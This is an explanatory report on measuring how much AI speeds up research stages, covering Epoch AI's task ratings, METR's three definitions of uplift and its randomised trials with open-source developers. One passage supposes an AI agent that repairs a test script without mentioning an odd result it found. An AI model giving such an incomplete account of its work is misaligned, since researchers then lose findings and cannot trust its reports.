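# Measuring how much AI speeds up each stage of research: ideas, implementation and analysis

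## The stages of research and why one productivity figure is not enough

AI systems built on large language models now help researchers with most parts of their work, including suggesting hypotheses, writing and repairing code, monitoring experiments and summarising results. They help more with some tasks than others, and AI companies, economists and independent research groups have been trying to measure how much they help, and where. Uplift is the factor by which access to AI raises a researcher's speed or output, compared with working without it. An uplift of 2 means that the researcher does the same work in half the time, or twice as much in the same time. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and a value below 1 means that it slows the researcher down.

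People want a productivity figure partly for forecasting. Many experts expect AI progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research by itself, and Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave this as its reason for wanting better measurements in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). For people in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as intended, the relative speed of safety and capabilities work matters as much. AI could speed up the building of more capable systems while doing less for the work of keeping them safe. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how its own researchers use AI, that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

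### A ten-day project

Suppose a researcher has ten working days to find out whether a training method makes a language model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to tell users what they want to hear.

The researcher spends the first two days on ideation, the stage of choosing a problem, forming a hypothesis and deciding which experiment to run. They read what others have tried, settle on one method and predict that a model trained this way will less often abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. For comparison, they plan to give a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training.

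The next five days go to implementation, the stage of writing code, preparing data, and launching and monitoring experiments. Here it means assembling a few thousand example conversations, adapting a training script, starting the runs, restarting the one that crashes overnight, and testing both models with a simulated user who pushes back on their answers.

The remaining three days go to analysis, which means checking results, interpreting them and deciding what they show. Suppose the specially trained model gives way half as often as the other. The method may have worked, or the model may now hold its position even when the user is right. The test conversations may also resemble the training ones so closely that the result would not hold anywhere else. The researcher reads transcripts, recalculates without the suspicious cases, and decides how strong a claim the evidence supports.

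### What a single multiplier hides

Suppose an AI assistant halves the time this researcher needs for implementation and changes nothing else. The project shrinks from ten days to seven and a half. It would also take seven and a half days if the assistant halved ideation and analysis but didn't help with code. Someone who timed only whole projects would report the same uplift in both cases, about 1.33. But in the first case analysis has become the longest stage, and a better coding tool would save less time than in the second, where implementation fills two-thirds of the project.

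The total measures how much time AI has saved. To predict what will slow the work next, we also need to know where the remaining time goes. OpenAI expects that as automation progresses, its own researchers will spend more of their effort on the tasks that AI can least easily take over, and that these tasks will become the bottlenecks.

The stages also affect one another. A researcher who can implement twice as fast will probably run more experiments, and somebody has to interpret the results, so a gain in one stage adds work to another. *Task substitution and uplift* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats this as a basic difficulty in measuring productivity, because AI affects tasks differently and people respond by changing how they divide their time.

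A case from microbiology shows how AI can speed up one stage of research more than others. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade finding out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. In 2024, before the result was published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with the team's own hypothesis at the top. If we count only the time taken to produce the idea, the speedup is enormous. But Penadés could recognise the first explanation as correct because the team had already done the laboratory work. A group starting from the list would still have had to test it. The account comes from *Conjecture machines*, an essay by the tool's maker, and one success does not tell us how often such lists contain the right answer. Still, the essay's full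 title refers to a new "validation bottleneck", which a single multiplier would miss.

AI may speed up the stages of AI research unevenly too. Faulty code often crashes or fails a test, but a bad hypothesis has no such visible fault when someone first proposes it. In *TASTE*, a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, Baig, Joren and Benton class both generating and evaluating research ideas as hard-to-verify tasks. If AI improves fastest on tasks that are easy to check, implementation should speed up more than ideas and analysis. This is a conjecture, and only measurements at each stage can test it.

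### From two parts to several hundred

Nobody has found a natural way to divide research into stages. METR notes that dividing time into tasks is often highly subjective and that economics has no standard way of doing it. Some schemes divide research much more finely than others, mostly because people designed them to suit the data they had.

The coarsest divisions of research have two parts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, separates planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and the AI model, Claude, made most of the execution decisions. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to test the research judgement of language models, splits AI research into engineering and non-engineering tasks. The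 non-engineering part includes research taste, roughly the intuition and good judgement that guide a researcher's decisions. A two-part division is easy to apply, but "non-engineering" groups the first day of the sycophancy project with the last, and an assistant that proposes good hypotheses may be poor at noticing that a test measures stubbornness.

The *TastyBench* split comes from interviews that Epoch AI carried out in 2024, reported in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). Owen spoke to eight researchers for an hour each about their daily work and what AI might take over within five years. Four had helped to develop large language models, at leading companies or in open-source projects. The others worked on post-training (improving a model after its main training), architectures and algorithms, or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The researchers described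 a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, and said they moved back and forth between these stages.

Owen sorted their answers into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication, and studying other work. In Owen's scheme, "designing experiments" means writing a first working version, making it efficient, and debugging it. Deciding which experiment to do falls under "creating hypotheses". Matching the schemes by their labels would therefore count several days of coding as ideation.

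Six of the eight stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, yet their accounts suggested that these take little dedicated time. One pointed out that an uninteresting choice of topic makes the rest of the project uninteresting too. Engineering and debugging took up long stretches of everyone's work. A stage's time share, the fraction of working time it takes, is therefore a poor guide to its importance. In the ten-day project, ideation has a time share of one fifth, but a bad choice in those two days can waste the other eight.

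All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two predicted that agents would implement experiments from plain-language descriptions within that time. Two others expected only modest help, and one interviewee called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% extremely optimistic. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The optimists were closer, and may have been too cautious about the date. Eight people are too few to establish the average share of time spent on any task, and Owen called their estimates approximate and speculative, so the interviews remain useful mainly as a description of the work.

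### Epoch AI's sixty tasks

Epoch AI returned to the subject in June 2026 with a much more detailed list, modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks that economists use to study automation. O\*NET itself is too coarse for AI research. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first task, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, could describe nearly everything they do.

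Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho drew on the literature and brainstorming to compile a list of tasks for AI research only. The list has six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate), which divide into subcategories and then into more than sixty tasks. "Run", for example, includes monitoring experiments in progress, keeping large hardware clusters working, and keeping models available to their users. They split a task whenever its parts might plausibly become automatable at very different times. They also divided tasks that call for taste more finely, because people seem to disagree about how well AI will do them.

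Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| 1 | Helps marginally, with a lookup or the polish of a write-up | Works as before |
| 2 | Assists, with meaningful speed-ups on parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces |
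| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works end to end | Little or nothing |

The ratings are the judgement of Denain, Kwon and Ho, who call the exercise quite subjective and published it in a newsletter whose posts, according to Epoch AI, represent only their writers' views. The ratings also don't measure uplift. A researcher may spend half a day supervising a task at level 4, and a move from level 1 to 2 may not save as much time as a move from 4 to 5. Averaging the ratings would also give a task that takes ten minutes a week the same weight as one that takes three days.

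Even so, the scheme spread quickly. OpenAI has sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by the six categories. Anthropic kept the rating scale but made its own list of tasks for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and arranged them in a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then did the rating. Such detail helps a company track its own work from month to month, but it makes the results harder to compare with outside experiments on, say, coding speed, because most outside studies observe only a handful of tasks.

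### Fitting six categories to three stages

Ideation, implementation and analysis are broad enough to fit most studies, and they separate choosing an experiment from interpreting its results. Epoch's categories only partly fit them. The middle column below follows OpenAI's short descriptions of the six.

| Epoch's category | What it covers | Nearest stage | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
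| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Ideation | A decision to continue depends on reading earlier results |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Ideation | Specifications for code belong with implementation |
| Build | Code and datasets | Implementation | Little trouble here |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Implementation | Serving users is not part of most research projects |
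| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, external work | Analysis | Reading outside work often serves ideation |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | None | Writing and meetings have no stage of their own |

"Design" is the hardest category to measure because it can include both ideation and engineering. If a company reports a sharp rise in AI use under that heading, the category total doesn't show whether the rise comes from agents that propose hypotheses, which would be important news about ideation, or from agents that draft technical specifications, which would be one more gain in engineering.

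"Communicate" only partly fits into the three stages. Six of Owen's eight interviewees discussed the importance of communication, mostly informal talk within a project, so it takes up researchers' time. Some of it contributes to another stage, as when a researcher drafting a paper discovers that a conclusion does not follow. The rest, such as status reports, falls outside all three. If AI halves the time a team spends on those reports, a study with only three stages will either miss the saving or attribute it to the wrong stage.

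Denain, Kwon and Ho based their list on the workflow of a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models, which limits its use for studying alignment research. A small alignment group that rents its hardware and has no customers would have almost nothing to enter under two of the three parts of "Run". Only two of Owen's interviewees described allocating resources and monitoring runs as substantial, separate jobs, and those with small experiments barely mentioned them. An alignment group that reused the ratings would need to reselect the relevant tasks and weight them by the hours it spends on each.

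### Cases that resist sorting

On the fifth day of the sycophancy project, the comparison model, which has had no special training, resists the simulated user far better than expected. After an afternoon's search, the researcher finds that the test script has been cutting opening phrases such as "I'm quite sure that" from every user message. The bug is trivial, but it suggests that the model yields more to a user's confidence than to the user's opinion, which is a better hypothesis than the one the project began with.

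If we sort by activity, the afternoon was implementation and the new hypothesis was ideation, even if it took only a minute to form. This seems right, and it fits Owen's account of research as recursive, with bugs and odd results prompting new hypotheses. But a record of hours will understate how much implementation contributes to ideas. It would be worse if an AI agent had repaired the script in four minutes without mentioning the odd result, because we would record an afternoon saved and have no sign that a hypothesis had been missed. Two of Owen's interviewees worried about something like this. One argued that in truly new work, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision it requires is part of the research. Having the agent report the odd result along with the repair would partly address that objection.

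Reading the literature belongs to whichever stage it serves. Seven of the eight interviewees mentioned studying other work, typically early in a project, and described it as distinct from creating hypotheses. Epoch puts external work under "Analyze". In the ten-day project, a researcher might spend most of the first day reading papers to see whether someone has already tried the method. That reading is ideation because it determines which experiment to run. Looking up how a software library works is implementation, and comparing the final result with published ones is analysis. A study that counted all reading as analysis would record little more than one day of ideation instead of two, and would credit the speedup from a good AI search tool to analysis, which the tool had hardly affected.

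Suppose that on day nine the researcher finds that the improvement vanishes whenever the wording of the test changes, and gives up on the method. Concluding that the effect is not real is analysis. Dropping the project in favour of another is ideation, since it settles what to do next, and Epoch likewise puts the choice of what to continue under "Decide". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of such next-step decisions. If so, ideation happens throughout the ten days, and assigning it only to the first two is a simplification. Such a decision may also take five minutes with or without AI, so it should be judged by whether it is right rather than by how quickly it is made.

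Delegating implementation to an AI agent makes that decision harder. One of Owen's interviewees asked whether an agent's report that it failed to implement a method means that the method does not work or that the agent made a mistake. A researcher who did not write the code has to find out which before abandoning the method. This extra analysis takes up some of the time that AI saved in implementation, so a study that timed only the coding would overstate the gain.

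Some alignment research involves no experiment at all. A person may spend months trying to say exactly what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction, or trying to prove that a system with certain goals would do so. The *Research taste* page on the online forum LessWrong lists writing on how to do such work, including a personal perspective on theoretical research by Mark Xu from 2022 and a case-study interview on conceptual research by Chi Nguyen from 2024. Ideation is easy to recognise here, and the search for gaps and counterexamples in an argument is a fair equivalent of analysis, but there is almost no implementation in the sense of code, data and runs. It is safer to record almost no hours for implementation than to count working out a proof, which would make an uplift measured on programmers seem to apply to mathematicians. We can then learn almost nothing about this part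 of the field from gains in implementation, which are the easiest to measure.

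## Three definitions of a speedup

A coding assistant speeds up a researcher's existing work and also changes what work they do. The manager of the ten-day sycophancy project could ask how much sooner the original plan would finish with the assistant. Or the manager could list what the researcher did last week and ask how long it would have taken without the assistant. Both questions are about time saved, but their answers can be very different.

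In May 2026, METR defined three kinds of uplift. "Old tasks" are the ones a person would do in a typical day if AI did not exist, and "new tasks" are the ones they choose knowing AI is available, including any they still do by hand. Uplift on old tasks is the time those tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks. Uplift in value is the factor by which the total value of the person's work rises, including the effect of any change in which tasks they do.

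### Documents and pull requests

METR's example is a software engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). Before AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer writes four of each a day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, while a document still takes an hour. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

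With AI, the old day's work would take four hours for the documents and two for the pull requests, or six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours instead of eight, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, a gain of 50%. Uplift in value depends on how documents and pull requests contribute to the value of a day's work. METR assumes that this value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, which favours a balanced day over a lopsided one. The old day then scores 4 and the new day about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

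These figures are fairly close together because the ratio between the times the two tasks take changed only by a factor of two. METR also gives an example where a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour afterwards, and the figures are further apart.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old day | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 of a pull request |
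| New day | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Old day's work, with AI | 6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| New day's work, without AI | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The engineer in the right-hand column could truthfully report a gain of 67% or of 200% for the same day.

### Why the order holds, and when it fails

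In both cases the measures come out in the same order, and METR shows that under certain assumptions they always do:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The engineer whose pull requests take half as long shows why value rises at least as much as uplift on old tasks. With AI, they could finish the old day's work in six hours and spend the other two on more of the same mix. They would end the day with five and a third documents and the same number of pull requests, which would raise the day's value by 33%. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, which must be at least as good, or they would have kept to the old mix.

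The upper limit comes from the engineer's choice before AI. In eight hours, they could have produced two-thirds of the new day's output, with the same two pull requests for every document. They preferred four of each, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, and value can't have risen by more than 50%. Economists have long used the same argument, with prices in place of hours, to bound changes in the cost of living.

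For both steps, METR assumes that people divide their time to maximise value and know how much AI speeds up each task. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) defines gains in value in two ways. If value has a natural unit, such as papers or revenue, the gain is a simple ratio. Otherwise, it is how many times as long the person would need without AI to produce something equally worthwhile. The two definitions agree if doing twice as much of every task doubles the total value. This is doubtful for research, because twice as many experiments on one question rarely teach us twice as much.

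This order may not hold when people misjudge how much AI helps. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI helps a lot with documents, and writes seven documents and two pull requests. That day's work would have taken nine hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is only about 13%, compared with 33% on old tasks. By METR's formula, the day is worth 6% less than a day before AI arrived.

Or suppose the engineer enjoys working with a coding agent and produces one document and fourteen pull requests. Uplift on new tasks is now 88%, and the day's value is again down by 6%. Kwa (2026), in a note on coding productivity at Anthropic, lists convenience, fun and company policy among the influences on how researchers spend their time. People may also accept slower work today because they are learning a tool they expect to be useful later.

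### Cadillac tasks

Even when people choose tasks sensibly, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. The gap is widest when AI makes a task quick that nobody would have done when it took longer. METR calls this a Cadillac task. Cunningham's draft *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026) compares AI to a fall in the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, with other car prices unchanged. Someone who buys the Cadillac only after the price falls gains less than the full price difference, because they were never willing to pay the old price.

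In research, the equivalent of the Cadillac may be a dashboard. Suppose the sycophancy researcher spends 38 hours of a week on ordinary work that AI does not affect, and 2 hours getting an agent to build an interactive dashboard for browsing the test conversations. Building it by hand would have taken 40 hours. The week's work would have taken 78 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 1.95, and the researcher seems to have done almost two weeks' work in one. Uplift on old tasks is 1. The researcher gave up 2 hours of ordinary work for the dashboard, so presumably expected it to be worth at least that much, but would not have spent 40 hours building it by hand. If nobody needs the dashboard, the week was worth 5% less than a week without AI.

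METR (2026) used a similar dashboard to explain the difference between speed and value in its survey of technical workers. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them started building personal apps once a model could produce a working one on the first attempt, which cut months of effort to minutes. But that person had built almost no apps before, which they take as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the effort they used to require. They suspect such tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

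Nobody has a good count of Cadillac tasks, though work that people would not have done without AI seems to be common. In a survey by Anthropic (2025), 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. In METR's (2026) study of coding transcripts, one staff member labelled eight pull requests and put three and a half of them in this group. They made up about 47% of the estimated time that person would have needed without AI. Some of this work may be valuable. The Anthropic figure includes testing and documentation, which are useful but tedious, and a researcher benefits from finally being able to run a control experiment that the project always needed.

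### The same problem inside a stage

Ideation, implementation and analysis are each a mix of tasks, so measuring them separately doesn't remove the difficulty. An estimate for the US economy shows how such a mix can mislead.

For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need to do the work in each conversation without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with AI. The estimated time saving was about 80%, a fivefold speedup. Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to tasks in O\*NET, the database of occupations, and applied the speedup from the conversations to the whole of each task.

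In METR's summary of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for O\*NET tasks that account for about 11% of work, weighted by wages. Hulten's theorem, a standard approximation, multiplies that share by the natural logarithm of the speedup. For a fivefold speedup, 0.11 × ln 5 gives a productivity gain of around 17%. The calculation assumes that as a task gets faster, people do just enough more of it to keep its share of their time unchanged.

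METR thinks the result is probably too high, although the 11% comes from the mix of work before AI, which might lead us to expect an underestimate. One O\*NET task covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Claude may well make turning source material into a memo five times faster, but that doesn't mean it speeds up invoices and financial statements as much, and those may have filled most of the time before AI. People may also ask for memos that they would never have written by hand. The total time spent on documents can stay the same while the mix shifts toward memos, so the time share doesn't reflect the shift. METR points out that with enough shifting of this kind, an arbitrarily high speedup on the requests we observe is compatible with an arbitrarily small uplift in value.

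Tamkin and McCrory had acknowledged part of this. They noted that their method treats Claude's estimates as reliable averages for every instance of a task, although people probably bring Claude the instances where they expect it to help most. They also could not see the time people spent checking its work outside the chat. In January 2026 Anthropic accounted for tasks Claude fails at, which cut the implied gain in annual productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2. The revision still assigned one speedup to each O\*NET task, so METR's objection applies to it too.

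The same thing can happen within the forty hours of implementation in the sycophancy project. Suppose that small scripts for plotting and converting data take four of those hours, and that AI makes the scripts five times faster to write and helps with nothing else. Implementing the original plan would then take 36.8 hours, a 9% speedup. But the researcher may still spend four hours on scripts and write five times as many. Someone reading the logs would then find a fivefold speedup on AI-assisted work, even though implementation still takes forty hours.

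Anthropic's staff described a milder version of this, reporting slightly less time spent and considerably more output on most kinds of coding work. Kwa's model of coding allows for this pattern by separating low-stakes code from high-stakes code. A single speedup figure for coding could misdescribe both. If each took half of coding time before AI, one set of assumptions that fits the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output gives a speedup of 22.6 times for low-stakes code and only 2.8 times for high-stakes code.

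### Matching the definition to the question

An alignment team that has committed to a fixed set of safety tests before a model's release needs to know its uplift on old tasks, because the work is already decided and only the finishing date is uncertain. Uplift on new tasks measures how much a team depends on AI tools, meaning how much longer its present workload would take without them. Forecasts of AI progress, and judgements about whether safety research is keeping up, require uplift in value, which nobody can measure just by timing the work.

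Some studies do not fit a single definition. A trial would measure uplift on old tasks if participants listed their tasks without considering AI. But in METR (2026), an update on trials with software developers, some participants said they had attempted different types of tasks with AI agents to take advantage of the agents' strengths. The differences in time may therefore not reflect differences in value.

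METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that drift by giving every participant the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two AI models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. However, METR chose the task, and it compared one AI model with another rather than with no AI.

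Survey questions can leave the mix of tasks unspecified. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". A researcher who had spent the month building dashboards could honestly choose a high or a low answer, depending on which mix of tasks they had in mind.

A speedup figure for one stage therefore means little until we know which tasks it covers, whether someone chose them with AI in mind, and whether the figure includes the work in that stage that people still do by hand. In an example from METR's transcript study, a day with four hours of coding at a fourfold speedup and four hours of meetings at no speedup has an overall speedup of 2.5.

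Whether a time share is measured before or after AI becomes available also matters. Cunningham calculates how a fivefold speedup in work that takes up 10% of a person's time affects their output. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 2, where substitution is fairly easy, output rises by 40% if the work took up 10% of the person's time before AI, but by 8.7% if it takes up 10% now that AI is available.

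To measure value more closely, Cunningham suggests asking people to list all their possible tasks and mark which they would do with AI and which without. Cunningham also suggests attaching a nuisance to every task, such as five minutes of CAPTCHAs, and seeing which tasks people drop. If a researcher would give up the dashboard to avoid five minutes of CAPTCHAs, it was not worth forty hours of work.

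## Controlled trials and screen recordings of coding work

To measure how much AI speeds up a task, we need to know how long the task would have taken without it, but a researcher can't write the same script for the first time both with and without AI. Comparing scripts they wrote with AI to others they wrote by hand doesn't solve this, because they probably used AI where they expected it to help, and the scripts may also differ in length and difficulty.

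In a randomised trial, a developer lists their tasks in advance, and the experimenter flips a coin for each one to decide whether the developer may use AI. Over many flips, the "AI allowed" and "AI forbidden" tasks should be about equally hard and equally suited to AI, so a difference in average time that is too large to be luck must come from AI. The tasks have to be listed before the flip because otherwise a developer with AI could split one job into three small ones and seem to have done more.

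### METR's trial of early 2025

Many early trials of coding assistants used exercises. In one by Peng and colleagues, developers with AI built a very basic web server 56% faster. To study real work, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting larger jobs into pieces of about two hours or less. They completed 110 of these tasks without AI and 136 on which they were allowed to use the AI tools available from February to June 2025.

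METR paid developers $150 an hour rather than by the task, because paying by the task might have encouraged them to split up their work or lower their standards. When they were allowed to use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could also choose not to use AI, so the trial measured the effect of having access to it.

Before each flip, the developer forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their times. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. They measured the effect as a change in time:

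S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S means that tasks took less time with AI. To convert S to an uplift, we divide 1 by 1 + S.

| | Change in task time | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
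| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

AI slowed the developers down, but they finished the study believing it had sped them up. The perception gap is the difference between self-reported and measured uplift for the same people and tasks. Here, self-reported uplift was 1.25 and measured uplift was 0.84. The 95% confidence interval for the change in time taken, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from +2% to +39%. The slowdown may have been too small to notice, but the 20% saving the developers reported is far outside this range.

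The measured figure comes from a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is what the model does not explain. The estimate of S is e^β − 1. The model includes the forecast because random assignment happened to make the AI-allowed tasks a little harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI compared with 106 for the others. The ratio of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for difficulty reduces it to 19%.

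Developers reported their own times, and screen recordings support those reports. On recorded tasks, the reported times gave a slowdown of 24%, and the recording lengths gave 25%. Although the developers were very wrong about AI's effect, people can apparently keep track of how long a task took and still misjudge how long it would have taken otherwise. Forbidden AI use doesn't explain the slowdown. Reviewers found it in only 3 of 54 recordings, and it could at most hide a speedup.

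The result applies to a narrow kind of work, done by developers who knew their code very well and had strict reviewers. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed these developers more on kinds of task they already knew. One developer, who was new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Much research code is closer to that case, since it is often short, new and unlikely to be maintained for years. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, suggests that these tools may be better suited to coding a small training experiment at an AI company than to the work in the trial. So even in early 2025, the trial was poor evidence about the five days of implementation in the sycophancy project. AI models have since improved so much that the 19% slowdown is mainly of historical interest. The perception gap may have persisted,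 because it depends on people's judgement as well as on the tools.

### Where the minutes went

The developers recorded their screens as they worked, and METR paid people who could program to label the recordings. They labelled 143 hours of video, 29% of the time the developers spent on the tasks, to a resolution of about ten seconds, using 27 detailed labels such as writing code and reading the description of a bug. METR then dropped recordings with cheating, long gaps, or a length far from the time the developer had reported, which left 84 hours covering 74 tasks.

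With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, and they also had to write prompts. They were idle somewhat more, with nothing happening on the screen. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so they spent some of their review time on code they then threw away. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and solving it by hand.

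Newman points out that these percentages are shares of unequal totals. Suppose a developer spends 30% of a 100-minute task writing code. With AI, the same task takes 119 minutes, and writing code takes 25% of it. The share has fallen by a sixth, but the developer still spends about 30 minutes writing code. On Newman's reading of METR's chart, developers did save some time on research and writing code, but they spent more than that on prompting, waiting and reviewing.

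The recordings show how a tool that writes code in seconds can lengthen a programming task, but they are less reliable for estimating the average share of time developers spent on each activity. METR told the labellers to start with the shortest videos, and they never labelled many of the tasks that AI slowed most. Developers also often didn't record small changes they made after a review. And a still screen could mean that the developer was thinking about what to do next or had left the desk.

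Nearly all of METR's labels describe implementation, and the method would be harder to apply to a whole research project. If we watched the sycophancy researcher scroll through test conversations, we couldn't tell whether they were looking for a bug in the test script or deciding what the results meant. The researcher could tell us if we asked soon enough. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a laboratory study from March 2026 in which ten experienced developers worked on an unfamiliar application with a coding assistant and were interviewed after each task. The interviews helped to connect what the developers asked the AI, what they did and what they understood. The study examines how people work with AI, but it can't measure uplift because all ten developers had the assistant.

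### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 joined them, from a wider range of projects that included smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR again randomised each task, but now paid $50 an hour.

In February 2026, METR reported a "speedup of -18%" for the returning developers and -4% for the new ones. These figures are changes in completion time, so tasks took 18% and 4% less time with AI. These are uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04. The confidence intervals run from −38% to +9% for the returning developers and from −15% to +9% for the new ones. Both include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

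METR believed that the true speedup was probably larger, but called its data only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown since early 2025. The main problem was a selection effect, meaning that the people or tasks in the study differed systematically from those left out. More developers were now refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably made this worse. Of the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI.

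A few such tasks can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 19.2 hours with it, a saving of 66%. If the developer submits only the first eight, even a perfectly run trial would find a saving of just 5%.

The right number isn't necessarily 66%. If the developer would not have spent 20 hours on either of those two tasks without AI, they are Cadillac tasks, worth doing only because AI made them much faster. They would then count towards uplift on new tasks but not on old tasks, and leaving them out would not distort an estimate of uplift on old tasks. Some of the withheld tasks were probably Cadillac tasks and others were probably ordinary work that developers no longer wanted to do by hand, but nobody knows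 the proportions.

Time had also become harder to measure. Suppose a developer runs agents on two tasks at once, each of which would take an hour by hand, and finishes both within an hour. If the developer reports an hour for each task, the trial shows no speedup, although they have done twice as much. Some of METR's participants worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it was forbidden. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

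### How much developers differ

An average near zero could hide large gains for some people and losses for others. In the first trial, AI appeared to slow three-quarters of the developers, but each had completed only about fifteen tasks, so the individual estimates are rough. At first, the only developer thought to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a speedup. After publication, a second developer told Becker and colleagues that they had misstated their own experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks brought the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero.

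An outside analysis of data from METR's second trial estimates that AI saved about 6% of developers' time across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. A model that lets the effect of AI vary from person to person puts the largest individual saving at 25%. Models of this kind pull each person's estimate towards the average, so the true spread could be wider.

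To allow for the missing data, the analyst then assumed that half the tasks and developers were absent from the sample and that these resembled the most favourable cases in it. This gave a time saving of about 20%, or an uplift of 1.25. It is only a rough guess, because the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly for the large difference it produced, and people who refused to join may have gained more than anyone who did. But it shows that the modest averages are compatible with a noticeably larger speedup, even without assuming tenfold gains.

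### Fast programs and fast researchers

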